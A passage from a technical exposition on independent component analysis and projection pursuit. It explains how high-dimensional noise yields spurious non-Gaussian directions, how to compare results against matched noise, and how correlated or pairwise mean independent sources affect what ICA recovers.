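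The projection of a fixed point $x$ onto a random unit direction in $p$ dimensions is roughly Gaussian with variance $\|x\|^2/p$, so points of equal length have roughly the same distribution of projections. If the points are also nearly orthogonal, their projections are nearly independent. The histogram of $n$ such points along one random direction therefore looks like $n$ independent draws from one Gaussian, whatever other structure the points have.

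In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) plot a random two-dimensional projection of the 1,001 corners of a regular simplex in 1,000 dimensions next to 1,001 Gaussian draws, and ask the reader to guess which is which. A regular simplex generalises the equilateral triangle, with every pair of corners equally far apart. They also show that when the points lie at different distances from the origin, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre but different widths. Two well-separated clusters are an exception, because a typical projection keeps them apart.

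Meckes puts numbers on the theorem. Let $w$ be a random direction, $f$ a bounded function without steep slopes, $\sigma^2$ the average squared length of the points divided by $p$, and $B$ the largest mean square of the data along any direction. For $\varepsilon$ above a small minimum,

$$\Pr\left[\,\Big|\frac1n\sum_i f(w^\top x_i) - \mathbb{E}f(\sigma Z)\Big| > \varepsilon\right] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(p-1)\varepsilon^2/(32B)},$$

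where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. For the corners of a cube with sides of length one in 10,001 dimensions, $B$ is ¼, and the chance of a discrepancy above 0.1 is at most about 5 in a million.

A related bound covers all such functions at once. It implies that the expected number of random directions one must try before finding a clearly non-Gaussian one grows exponentially in $p$. The constants are poor (for data with unit variance, the bound is vacuous below a few hundred thousand dimensions), and Meckes does not claim that the bound is sharp. Even if non-Gaussian directions are this rare, a direction that ICA finds need not reflect real structure.

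### Perfect clusters in pure noise

That conclusion doesn't follow, because ICA does not choose its directions at random. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the data points, so that $Xw$ lists their positions along $w$. If the points are linearly independent, which requires $p \ge n$, the equation

$$Xw = t$$

has a solution for every target $t$. Take the two points $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$ and ask for a direction that sends the first to $+1$ and the second to $-1$. The answer is $w = (-0.6,\,0.8)$.

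With more points, let $t$ be $+1$ for half of them and $-1$ for the rest. The solution is a direction along which the data form two perfect clusters. Whatever the data are, such a direction exists for every way of dividing the points, and 20 points can be divided into two groups of ten in 92,378 ways.

The clusters can also be far apart. If $X$ contains independent standard Gaussian noise, the shortest solution has a squared length of about $n/(p-n)$. Rescaling it to a unit vector puts the clusters at about $\pm\sqrt{p/n - 1}$. With twice as many dimensions as points they are at $\pm1$, and with ten times as many they are at $\pm3$. Projecting the same noise onto a random direction would give a single hump with a standard deviation of 1.

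If $n$ linearly independent points are centred and then whitened in every direction in which they vary, they always form a regular simplex with $n$ corners. (With three clusters, this is the equilateral triangle described earlier.) Brain scans, photographs and random numbers all become the same simplex, up to a rotation. Nearly all of its projections look Gaussian, as Dasgupta and colleagues' example shows, but for every way of dividing the points into two groups, there is also a projection in which the groups form two perfect clusters. The values of an ICA component computed from the simplex therefore contain no information about the data. Analysts usually avoid this by keeping far fewer principal components than data points before they whiten.

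### The ratio of dimensions to samples

Having more samples than dimensions rules out perfect clusters but not spurious non-Gaussian directions. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied Gaussian data with no structure as $n$ and $p$ both grow. If $p/n$ goes to infinity, then for any given distribution, some projection approximates it. If $p/n$ goes to zero, all projections become Gaussian, including the one that a search would pick. If $p/n$ approaches a positive constant, projections can approximate some non-Gaussian distributions but not others. Bickel and colleagues warn that this limits what ICA can detect in high-dimensional data, whatever index it uses. Sparse projections, which involve only a few of the $p$ variables, are an exception because they all look Gaussian in the limit.

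Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, measured how far a projection of noise can get from a standard Gaussian when $p/n$ is constant. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible value is exactly $\sqrt{p/n}$, or 0.1 with 100 samples per dimension and 0.5 with four. A projection that reaches this maximum is itself Gaussian, with excess variance that whitening would remove.

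They also show that once $n$ exceeds $p$, no projection of the noise can approach a distribution with only finitely many values. Perfect clusters are therefore impossible, though blurred ones can still occur. More generally, their theorem implies that at most a fraction $p/n$ of the points can sit exactly on chosen values, which makes sense because $w$ has only $p$ coefficients to adjust.

There are also positive guarantees when $p/n$ is small. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, search for perpendicular directions along which the data are as far as possible from Gaussian in Wasserstein distance. As in non-Gaussian component analysis, they assume a few signal dimensions and an independent remainder, which here need only be nearly Gaussian. If $p/n$ is below some constant, the distance measured in the sample is close to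 the true one in every direction at once, with an error of at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{C}{n^{1/4}}.$$

The search's scores are then reliable enough that each direction it returns has a component of length at most $2/\mathrm{SNR}$ in the Gaussian remainder. The signal-to-noise ratio SNR is high when all the signal directions are about equally non-Gaussian and the remainder is much closer to Gaussian.

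The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues do not give a value for the constant that $p/n$ must stay below, and halving the second error term takes 16 times as many samples. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the best direction, and they leave designing an efficient algorithm to do so to future work. They point out that when $p/n$ is large, there is no way to tell whether a direction comes from signal or noise.

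### Searching for low kurtosis

*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) examines the search for the direction with the lowest kurtosis, which will be familiar to ICA users. As the cluster formula showed, this direction separates two clusters of similar size. In the paper's model, the signal occupies $r$ of the $p$ dimensions, and the other $m = p - r$ contain only Gaussian noise.

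Excess kurtosis cannot go below $-2$, which it reaches when half the points have one value and half have another. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that if $n$ is even and $m \ge n-1$, some direction in the pure noise reaches exactly $-2$. They prove this by applying the $Xw = t$ construction to centred data. The true excess kurtosis along this direction is 0, and the direction is perpendicular to the one that separates the clusters. The correct direction has a higher sample kurtosis, so even a perfect optimiser minimising kurtosis would return the noise direction instead.

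With more samples the noise no longer reaches $-2$, but it still produces spurious minima. Along one fixed direction of Gaussian noise, sample kurtosis has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24/n}$. Grozavescu and Girolami consider $m$ perpendicular directions and prove that the lowest value among them is typically below zero by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log m/n}$, as long as $m$ is not too large compared with $n$. A full search also covers all the directions in between and goes much lower. On pure noise with 4 to 252 dimensions and 400 to 25,600 samples, the lowest excess kurtosis that their search found was about

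$$-6.36\sqrt{m/n},$$

until it came near the floor of $-2$.

With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the formula gives a kurtosis of $-0.64$, which is 13 times the standard deviation of the sample kurtosis along a fixed direction. Two equal clusters would have the same kurtosis if their means were 2.3 within-cluster standard deviations apart. So even with 100 samples per dimension, noise can look like a moderately clear division into two groups. The formula is a fit rather than a theorem, and a different dependence on $m$ fits almost as well, so extrapolating to thousands of dimensions is risky.

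If an analyst knows which dimensions can contain signal, for example from the physics of the measuring device, one remedy is to search only those. Mixing in Gaussian noise only pulls excess kurtosis towards zero, as in the two-cluster case. A signal with negative excess kurtosis therefore has its true minimum inside the signal subspace, so a search restricted to that subspace can still find it. In simulations with four signal dimensions, the largest error in sample kurtosis grew roughly in proportion to $p$ for the unrestricted search but did not depend on $p$ for the restricted search.

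The benefit of knowing the subspace in advance depends on how hard it is to estimate from the data with PCA. Grozavescu and Girolami measured the gain, or signal strength, that each step needs. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, PCA needed a gain of 2.2 to capture the right direction, while the kurtosis search inside the known subspace needed 0.92. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples, PCA needed only 0.22 and the kurtosis search 0.49, so knowing the subspace in advance no longer helped. The point at which the advantage disappears depends heavily on the details of the model.

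Even inside a known subspace, searching more dimensions requires a larger gain. Grozavescu and Girolami's theory suggests that the required gain should grow as the number of searched dimensions to the power 1/8, but the measured exponent was 0.325. Going from 2 to 32 dimensions therefore multiplied the required gain by about 2.5 instead of 1.4. This range is too narrow to establish whether the growth follows a power law.

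Testing the winning direction on fresh data can reveal a false result, but it does not help the search find the right direction. The unrestricted search's directions had an excess kurtosis near zero on held-out samples, which showed that they were spurious. But when Grozavescu and Girolami used held-out data to choose among candidates, the right direction was not among them because the search had never found it.

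### Spikes and bumps

A search for high kurtosis can overfit by singling out one point rather than dividing the points into two groups. Suppose the data are 1,000 samples of standard Gaussian noise in 256 dimensions, and $w$ points towards one of them. That sample projects to about $\sqrt{256} = 16$, while the others project to Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1. This one point raises the excess kurtosis to about 40. In a similar test with 256 dimensions, Grozavescu and Girolami aimed $w$ at the sample furthest from the centre and got 88.

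If the samples are successive moments in a recording, such a component is almost flat except for one isolated spike. These spikes appear when there are too few samples or a lot of noise, and Särelä and Vigário (2003) warned about them in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*. In a brain recording, a reader could mistake one for a brief event in the brain.

They also describe a more severe form, in which the components have broad bumps instead of spikes. It occurs when the power spectrum follows a $1/f$ curve, so slow fluctuations are much stronger than fast ones. Neighbouring samples then have similar values, so a direction that picks out one moment also picks out the moments around it, and there are far fewer independent samples than recorded ones. A minute of signal at 1,000 samples per second has 60,000 samples, but if the signal changes appreciably only every half second,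 only about 120 of them are independent. With 120 sensors, that is close to the point where noise can form any pattern.

Särelä and Vigário produced both effects in artificial signals and in magnetoencephalograms (recordings of the brain's magnetic field). They argue that the bumps are unavoidable within the strict ICA model, which ignores the order of the samples. As remedies, they propose making the estimation more robust or modeling more of the data's structure.

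### Comparing with matched noise

A component's score therefore needs to be compared with the scores the same search can reach in noise. Some projections of noise may exist but be too hard to compute. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) characterise exactly which projections a broad class of algorithms, including many that follow gradients, can find in standard Gaussian data with $n$ proportional to $p$. They see projections outside this set as the ones that suggest real structure.

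For an ordinary dataset, the analyst can make a similar comparison by simulating 99 Gaussian datasets with the same number of samples and the same covariance as the real data. The analyst runs the whole procedure on each one, with the same dimension reduction, contrast and number of restarts, and records the best score. If the real data were also Gaussian, their best score would beat all 99 simulated scores about 1 time in 100. Matching the covariance matters mainly when PCA discards some dimensions first, because otherwise whitening removes any difference. For recordings over time, the simulated data should also have the same power spectrum, or the comparison will miss the bumps.

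Comparison with random directions is much weaker because the search selects an unusual direction even in noise. *ICA Lens*, which applies ICA to language-model activations, uses this comparison as a baseline. Suppose a search of 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions returns a component with an excess kurtosis of $-0.5$. For Gaussian data, excess kurtosis along random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the component appears to be about ten standard deviations from zero. Even the lowest of a million random directions would reach only about $-0.2$. But by Grozavescu and Girolami's formula, the same search on pure noise reaches about $-0.64$, so the component is less extreme than one found in noise alone.

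A direction can score higher than matched Gaussian noise without being special. Suppose half the points have a variance of 0.5 in every direction and the other half 1.5, as might happen if a recording has quiet and loud periods. Dasgupta and colleagues' result implies that nearly every projection is then a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about 0.75. With enough samples, almost any direction would pass the test. A stricter comparison keeps the length of each whitened data point and randomises only its direction. If a component also scores higher than this noise, neither the search nor the varying lengths can easily explain its score.

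## Sources that depend on one another

Fresh data can expose a direction that fits only noise, but they do not help when the sources depend on one another, because the dependence is part of the distribution the data come from. Schell (2023), in *A Robustness Analysis of Blind Source Separation*, takes an example from the cocktail party problem. If the people are talking to each other, their voices are not independent, for instance because one person usually stops when another starts. Schell found little rigorous work on how much such violations matter, and constructed a separation method whose error grows continuously with the size of the violation. That guarantee does not cover the standard ICA algorithms, for which the damage depends on the kind of dependence. The simplest kind is linear correlation.

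### Correlated sources

Whitening makes the outputs of ICA uncorrelated, so if the true sources are correlated, the outputs cannot match all of them. Two variables with variance one behave like arrows of length one, with a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore 60 degrees apart, but the outputs must be 90 degrees apart. The best compromise shares the extra 30 degrees equally, so each output is 15 degrees from its source and has a correlation of $\cos 15° = 0.966$ with it. For two sources with correlation $\rho$, the best average match is

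$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho}+\sqrt{1-\rho}}{2},$$

which is 0.999 at $\rho = 0.1$, 0.966 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.894 at $\rho = 0.8$. The average absolute correlation between true and recovered sources, after the best matching, is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common score in simulations.

Outputs can still be a fair amount mixed when the MCC is 0.966. At $\rho = 0.5$, the best first output is $1.115\,s_1 - 0.299\,s_2$, and the corresponding column of the mixing matrix is $0.966\,a_1 + 0.259\,a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the true columns. If each column mapped how strongly one brain area reaches each electrode, the first map would include about a quarter of the second area's true map.

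With more sources, the limit can be lower. The limit is the average of the square roots of the eigenvalues of the sources' correlation matrix. For 100 sources with pairwise correlations of 0.5, it is 0.771.

ICA may not reach the limit, because its contrast function selects the rotation using only the data. Suppose $s_2 = \rho s_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$, where $e$ is independent of $s_1$ and neither is Gaussian. The data are then a linear mixture of $s_1$ and $e$, so a valid ICA method returns $s_1$ exactly, along with $e$, the part of $s_2$ that $s_1$ does not explain. The MCC between these outputs and the sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ is 0.933 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.8 at $\rho = 0.8$. An analyst who thinks of $s_1$ as a cause of $s_2$ might prefer recovering $s_1$ and $e$ to recovering $s_1$ and $s_2$.

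Even without the whitening step, ICA can return nearly uncorrelated outputs from correlated sources. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015) generated two non-Gaussian sources with a correlation of 0.499 and ran maximum-likelihood ICA without requiring uncorrelated outputs. The outputs still had a correlation of only 0.01, because the likelihood assumes independence. An analyst therefore can't infer correlations between the sources from correlations between ICA components.

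Sasaki and colleagues replaced the independent density with one proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i m_{ii}|s_i| - \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}|s_i - s_j|\Big).$$

The second sum favours sources that take similar values, and the fit estimates the weights $m_{ij}$ along with the unmixing matrix. On the same data, this model returned components with a correlation of 0.472. It assumes a particular form of dependence, with heavy-tailed sources and positive links between them. If the sources violated those assumptions, the estimated correlations would again be an artifact of the model.

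### Pairwise mean independence

If the sources are uncorrelated but still dependent, whitening is still valid, but the data may not determine the remaining rotation. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) gives an example from economics. The price of a good and the quantity sold both respond to demand shocks and supply shocks. Economic theory generally suggests that neither shock should predict the other, but it doesn't rule out both being large in the same periods.

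Pairwise mean independence expresses this idea. Knowing one source never changes the expected value of another, although it may change its spread:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid s_j] = \mathbb{E}[s_i] \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

The condition is weaker than independence and stronger than zero correlation. For example, if $s_1$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $s_1$ and $s_1^2$ are uncorrelated, but the condition fails because $s_1$ determines $s_1^2$.

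Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, prove that $A$ is identifiable if it is invertible and the sources are pairwise mean independent and "sufficiently general". The result also covers every set of zero conditions between independence and pairwise mean independence, including the models that Mesters and Zwiernik studied earlier.

The proof uses cumulants, which generalise variance and excess kurtosis to several variables. For whitened sources with mean zero, the fourth-order cumulant $\kappa_{ijkl}$ is the average of $s_is_js_ks_l$ minus the value that average would have if the sources were Gaussian. The entry $\kappa_{iiii}$ is the excess kurtosis of source $i$, and for $i \neq j$ the entry $\kappa_{iijj}$ is the covariance of $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$. This covariance is positive if the two sources tend to be large in magnitude at the same time.

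Independence makes every entry with mixed indices zero. Pairwise mean independence only requires zeros where one index appears once and another fills all the remaining places, as in $\kappa_{ijjj}$. These entries vanish because

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i s_j^3] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_j^3\,\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid s_j]\big] = 0.$$

With five sources there are 70 distinct fourth-order entries. Independence leaves 5 of them free, and pairwise mean independence leaves 50.

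Fewer zeros can still determine a rotation. If a direction starts at source $j$ and turns slightly towards source $i$, its kurtosis changes at a rate of $4\kappa_{ijjj}$. The zeros therefore make every source axis a stationary point of kurtosis, where a small turn leaves kurtosis unchanged to first order. One can find the sources by looking for a full set of perpendicular stationary directions. Ribot and colleagues build on their earlier theorem that such a set, if it exists, is generically unique.

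The case of two sources needs only school algebra. Let $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ be the excess kurtoses and $c$ the covariance of the squares. In the direction at angle $\theta$ from the $s_1$ axis, the excess kurtosis is

$$K(\theta) = \kappa_1\cos^4\theta + \kappa_2\sin^4\theta + 6c\,\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta.$$

Apart from the two axes, the stationary points satisfy

$$\tan^2\theta = \frac{\kappa_1 - 3c}{\kappa_2 - 3c}.$$

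Turning a direction by 90 degrees replaces $\tan^2\theta$ with its reciprocal. If $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ both equal $3c$, every direction is stationary. Otherwise, a second perpendicular pair of stationary directions exists only if the ratio equals 1, which requires $\kappa_1 = \kappa_2$. If the kurtoses differ, the true pair is therefore the only perpendicular pair of stationary directions.

At fourth order, "sufficiently general" means that no two sources have the same excess kurtosis. At third order, it means that at most one source has zero skewness. Ribot and colleagues also derived a polynomial for each order from five to nine that must not equal zero. The one for order nine has 752 terms. They leave open the exact condition when cumulants of all orders are available.

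The weaker assumption, pairwise mean independence, is not always enough to separate two independent non-Gaussian sources with the same distribution, although ICA can separate them. In the example of the two radio transmitters, the signals are independent, so they are also pairwise mean independent. Their sum and difference are pairwise mean independent too, because when one is non-zero, the other is zero, and when one is zero, the other is equally likely to be positive or negative. An analyst who assumes only pairwise mean independence therefore can't tell whether the sources are the transmitters' signals or the sum and difference of those signals. Ribot and colleagues illustrate the same problem with points spread evenly over a square.

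Pairwise mean independence requires each source to be mean independent of every other, and Ribot and colleagues prove that none of these requirements can be dropped. Suppose the condition holds in one direction only: knowing $s_2$ never changes the expected value of $s_1$, but knowing $s_1$ can change the expected value of $s_2$. The cumulants of any given order then generically fail to determine $A$. With two sources, only the $s_2$ axis still has to be a stationary point of kurtosis. Kurtosis always has both a maximum and a minimum on the circle of directions, and in general these are not perpendicular, so at least two different rotations meet the remaining requirement. Pairwise mean independence is therefore the weakest usable condition of its kind. This result does not rule out identifying $A$ from other information, such as the order of the samples in time.

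### A shared, fluctuating scale

Pairwise mean independence often holds when several sources become strong or weak together. Let $s_i = \sigma\varepsilon_i$, where the signals $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the positive scale $\sigma$ is common to all sources and independent of the signals. A large $s_1$ suggests that $\sigma$ is large, so $s_2$ is probably far from zero. But $s_1$ gives no information about $\varepsilon_2$, including its sign, so the mean of $s_2$ given $s_1$ is still zero. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, show that the squares of any two sources have a covariance equal to the variance of $\sigma^2$.

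Sharing a scale has a simple effect on kurtosis. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = 1$, let $m = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^4]$, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the excess kurtoses of the underlying signals. Substituting into the formula for $K(\theta)$ gives

$$K(\theta) = m\,(k_1\cos^4\theta + k_2\sin^4\theta) + 3(m-1).$$

The term in brackets is the kurtosis of the underlying independent signals. The shared scale multiplies this kurtosis by $m$ and adds the same constant in every direction. The sources are identifiable by Mesters and Zwiernik's fourth-moment condition if the signals all have different fourth moments.

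If the underlying signals are Gaussian, however, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are zero and only the constant remains. The data are then spherical, meaning their density depends only on the distance from the origin. Spherical sources are uncorrelated and pairwise mean independent, and each can be far from Gaussian, with a large excess kurtosis. But no method can recover their axes from any amount of data, because every rotation leaves the density unchanged. Comon's rule that at most one source may be Gaussian therefore does not carry over to dependent sources.

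The added constant can also make ICA recover the wrong directions when the sources are identifiable in principle. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive, kurtosis is still highest along one of the true axes. If they are negative, mixing brings the bracketed term closer to zero, so a large constant makes kurtosis positive everywhere and highest between the axes. An algorithm that maximizes squared kurtosis then selects mixtures of the sources.

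This probably explains one result in Mesters and Zwiernik's simulations. They gave two sources a common scale drawn from an exponential distribution, for which $m = 6$. For signals whose distribution has two well-separated humps ($k = -1.62$), the formula gives an excess kurtosis of 5.3 on the true axes and 10.1 halfway between them. Over 1,000 datasets of 200 samples each, FastICA had an average error of 0.66 and JADE 0.67, on a measure that is 0 for perfect recovery and 1 for a rotation by 45 degrees. Both did worse than a random rotation, which would average about 0.44. In larger simulations with two other signal distributions, FastICA did not improve with more data.

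Mesters and Zwiernik's own method, which requires only that fourth-moment entries be zero when an index appears in them an odd number of times, had an error as low as 0.12 on the two-humped signals. Its advantage is hard to interpret because both sources seem to have had the same distribution in every test, which violates the condition that their fourth moments differ. In the test with Gaussian signals, the data were spherical and so contained no information about the rotation, but the method's error was only about 0.3. Something other than the data, perhaps the starting point of the search, must have lowered its error.

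Other work is more favourable to ordinary ICA. Kawanabe and Müller (2005), in *Estimating Functions for Blind Separation When Sources Have Variance Dependencies*, allow each source its own fluctuating scale, with any dependence between the scales. They prove that many standard algorithms are still consistent under mild conditions, and they separated two speech signals whose loudness rose and fell together. This consistency is local, meaning that with enough data one solution of the algorithm's equations is close to the true sources, but there may be spurious solutions elsewhere. They also describe an algorithm by Hyvärinen and Hurri that uses the dependence to find outputs whose squares are strongly correlated with each other's squares a moment later. Hyvärinen and Hurri proved that its global optimum is correct if the pattern of these correlations is rich enough.

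### What ordinary ICA returns

Kawanabe and Müller's result has a counterpart for all pairwise mean independent sources. As Cardoso's analysis of the likelihood showed, a set of outputs is stationary when $\psi(y_i)$ and $y_j$ have an average product of zero, where $\psi$ is a function that depends on the contrast. At the true sources,

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(s_i)\,s_j] = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_i)\,\mathbb{E}[s_j \mid s_i]\big] = 0,$$

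whatever $\psi$ is. The true axes are therefore stationary points for every smooth contrast. As with the transmitters and the $-\log\cosh$ contrast, however, they need not be the optimum.

Consider ICA that looks for two perpendicular directions with the largest possible sum of squared excess kurtoses. From the formula for $K(\theta)$, this sum is a quadratic function of $\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$ that curves upwards, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The best rotation is either the true one or exactly 45 degrees away from it. The true axes win if

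$$\kappa_1^2 + \kappa_2^2 > \tfrac18(\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 6c)^2.$$

For independent sources, $c = 0$ and this holds unless both kurtoses are zero. Strong positive or negative dependence between the squares can reverse it.

Ribot and colleagues tested this kind of failure on two-source distributions formed as a weighted sum of an independent pair, with weight $1-\alpha$, and a pairwise mean independent pair, with weight $\alpha$. The second pair lies inside a diamond, so when one coordinate is large, the other must be small. They report that, with a million samples, FastICA, JADE and a third ICA method recovered the true sources for small $\alpha$ but failed from $\alpha = 0.6$. Their own algorithm, which looks for the zeros implied by pairwise mean independence instead of those implied by independence, succeeded at every $\alpha$ tested.

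At $\alpha = 1$ the true sources have excess kurtoses of $-0.14$ and $-1.41$, and the covariance of their squares is $-0.52$. At 45 degrees to the true axes, both outputs have an excess kurtosis of $-1.17$, and the sum of squared kurtoses is 2.76, compared with 2.02 on the true axes. ICA therefore fails because the optimum of its objective is not at the true axes, and more samples cannot help. The exact threshold is less certain. With the true fourth cumulants, the inequality above fails only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.71, so the reported value of 0.6 may depend partly on how the algorithms work in practice.

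The true axes are not locally stable in general, although Ribot and colleagues argue that small deviations from them lower the score. At $\alpha = 1$, turning the axes by 10 degrees raises the sum from 2.02 to 2.07, and an algorithm that started very close to the correct answer would move away from it.

However, the new algorithm needs a lot of computation. It estimates all the fourth-order cumulants, then uses gradient descent over rotations to minimise the sum of the squared entries $\kappa_{ijjj}$. This search has many local minima, and the number of random starts it needed grew roughly as $10^{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of sources. With 25 starts, it failed when there were five or more sources. If the trend continued, ten sources would take about 100 million starts, and ICA of brain recordings often involves dozens of sources.

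Ribot and colleagues also applied the methods to an electroencephalogram, a recording of electrical activity from 64 electrodes on the scalp. The data had 91,648 samples, and they kept the first five principal components, which explained 93 percent of the variance. For each method, they computed what fraction of the size of the array of fourth cumulants came from entries that should be zero.

| Method | Distance to pairwise mean independence | Distance to independence |
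|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| FastICA | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| JADE | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| ICA with the new method's optimiser | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| New method | 0.09 | 0.56 |

Most of the gap between 0.41 for FastICA and 0.09 for the new method does not come from the weaker assumption, since ICA with the same optimiser reached 0.10. That figure is the best of 50 starts on this measure, and the start that was best by ICA's own measure had a distance of 0.18. The new method directly minimises the quantity in the first column, so it ought to score well there. Fifty starts may be too few to find its optimum, since the trend in the simulations suggests that five sources need about 1,000.

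The second column is more informative. No method got below 0.54, so by this measure none found a rotation that made the five components close to independent. The true sources in the recording are unknown. The only outside check was that one of the new method's components matched eye blinks, which ICA users commonly look for.

### Two components from one variable

In the most extreme kind of dependence, one source determines another. Ribot and colleagues give an example in which $s_1$ is a standard Gaussian variable and

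$$s_2 = \frac{s_1^2 - 1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ both have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated. The points $(s_1, s_2)$ lie on a parabola, so a single number describes each point. A recording might look like this if one channel contained a signal and another contained that signal's power.

Here $s_1$ is mean independent of $s_2$, because the two values of $s_1$ that give the same $s_2$ have opposite signs and are equally likely. But $s_2$ is not mean independent of $s_1$, because $s_1$ determines it, so one requirement of pairwise mean independence fails. Losing one requirement generally destroys identifiability. In this case, though, the fourth cumulants still determine the mixing matrix, because $\kappa_{1222}$ and $\kappa_{2111}$ both happen to be zero and the two sources have different excess kurtoses, 0 and 12.

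The covariance of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ is 4, so the excess kurtosis at angle $\theta$ from the $s_1$ axis is

$$K(\theta) = 12\sin^4\theta + 24\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = 12(1-\cos^4\theta).$$

Let $s_1$ be a standard Gaussian variable and let $s_2 = (s_1^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the two are uncorrelated but $s_1$ determines $s_2$. The excess kurtosis of a projection rises from 0 on the $s_1$ axis to 9 at 45 degrees and 12 on the $s_2$ axis. ICA that finds one direction at a time by maximizing kurtosis therefore returns $s_2$ first. It then returns $s_1$, because the second direction must be perpendicular to the first. The analyst gets two components, although there is only one underlying variable.

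A joint search maximizes the sum of squared kurtoses. This sum is $0^2 + 12^2 = 144$ on the axes of $s_1$ and $s_2$ and $9^2 + 9^2 = 162$ for the pair at 45 degrees, so the search instead returns $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, each a blend of the variable and its square. The axes of $s_1$ and $s_2$ are a stationary point, but they minimize the sum.

Mutual information cannot be used to choose between rotations, because it is infinite for all of them. The points lie on a curve, which has no area, while independent outputs with the same marginal distributions would spread over a region of the plane. ICA returns as many components as there are dimensions left after whitening, which may differ from the number of variables that generated the data. In this example, a scatter plot of the two outputs would immediately show their dependence, but with many components and some noise, an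 analyst would have to look for it deliberately.

### Groups and neighbourhoods

When some sources depend on one another and others do not, recovering groups of sources may be better than recovering single ones. Independent subspace analysis assumes that the sources fall into groups that are independent of one another, but it allows any dependence within a group. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, give the example of a party where separate groups discuss unrelated topics. Each group of sources occupies a subspace of the whitened data. The method recovers the subspaces but not the rotation within each one, just as the three clusters determined a plane but not the axes in it.

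The objective is the mutual information between groups. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* splits it into two parts:

$$I(\text{groups}) = I(\text{all coordinates}) - \sum_{\text{groups}} I(\text{coordinates within the group}).$$

Minimising the first part is ordinary ICA, and the second part rewards dependence within groups. This suggests the shortcut of running ICA and then grouping its components by how strongly they depend on each other. Earlier computer studies had found that this often did as well as algorithms designed for subspaces, and sometimes better.

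Szabó and colleagues prove that the shortcut is exact under a condition on the entropy $H$. Within each group, every weighted sum of the coordinates $u_i$, with squared weights that add to one, must satisfy

$$H\Big(\sum_i w_iu_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i^2 H(u_i).$$

A mixture of coordinates within a group must therefore have at least as much entropy as the weighted average of the coordinates' entropies. Spherical groups meet this condition with equality because all their directions have the same entropy, and so do elliptical groups after rescaling. Groups of two sources also qualify if their joint distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. The theorem doesn't cover groups that fail the condition, and ICA might mix their sources with those of other groups. Even when the theorem applies, the analyst has to work out which components belong together, and eight components can be split into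 four pairs in 105 ways.

In a subspace without preferred axes, only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged are meaningful, such as the group's energy, which is the sum of its squared coordinates. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (1999), in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, applied subspaces to photographs and obtained features insensitive to small shifts of a pattern. A single linear component changes sign when light and dark stripes swap, but the energy of a group can stay the same.

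Topographic ICA replaces separate groups with overlapping neighbourhoods. Hyvärinen and colleagues place the components on a line or a grid and let each source have a scale that depends on hidden variables in its neighbourhood. Nearby sources share some of these variables, so they tend to be active together, while distant sources are independent. Aalto University's *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics* describes every neighbourhood as a subspace of its own. The method maximises an approximate likelihood

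$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}\Big[G\Big(\sum_i h(i,j)\,y_i^2\Big)\Big],$$

where $h(i,j)$ is 1 if components $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $G$ can be minus the square root. To see how this arranges the components, suppose that two of them both equal 1 at some moment. If they contribute to the same neighbourhood sum, it adds $-\sqrt2$, or about $-1.41$, to the score. If they contribute to two separate sums, these add $-2$. The score is therefore higher when components that are active at the same time are close together on the grid.

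The analyst chooses the neighbourhoods in advance, and the method arranges its components on the grid even if the sources have no such arrangement. The choice of $G$ also assumes heavy-tailed sources. In Mesters and Zwiernik's test with a common exponential scale, topographic ICA had an error of 0.05 on signals with a sharp central peak and 0.91 on those with two separate humps, almost as large as the error from a 45-degree rotation. *Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) extended the model so that neighbours may also be linearly correlated. A wrong choice of neighbourhoods can make the components themselves harder to identify, so the same group's later model estimates a link for every pair of sources from the data.

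## Evidence from brain recordings and image patches

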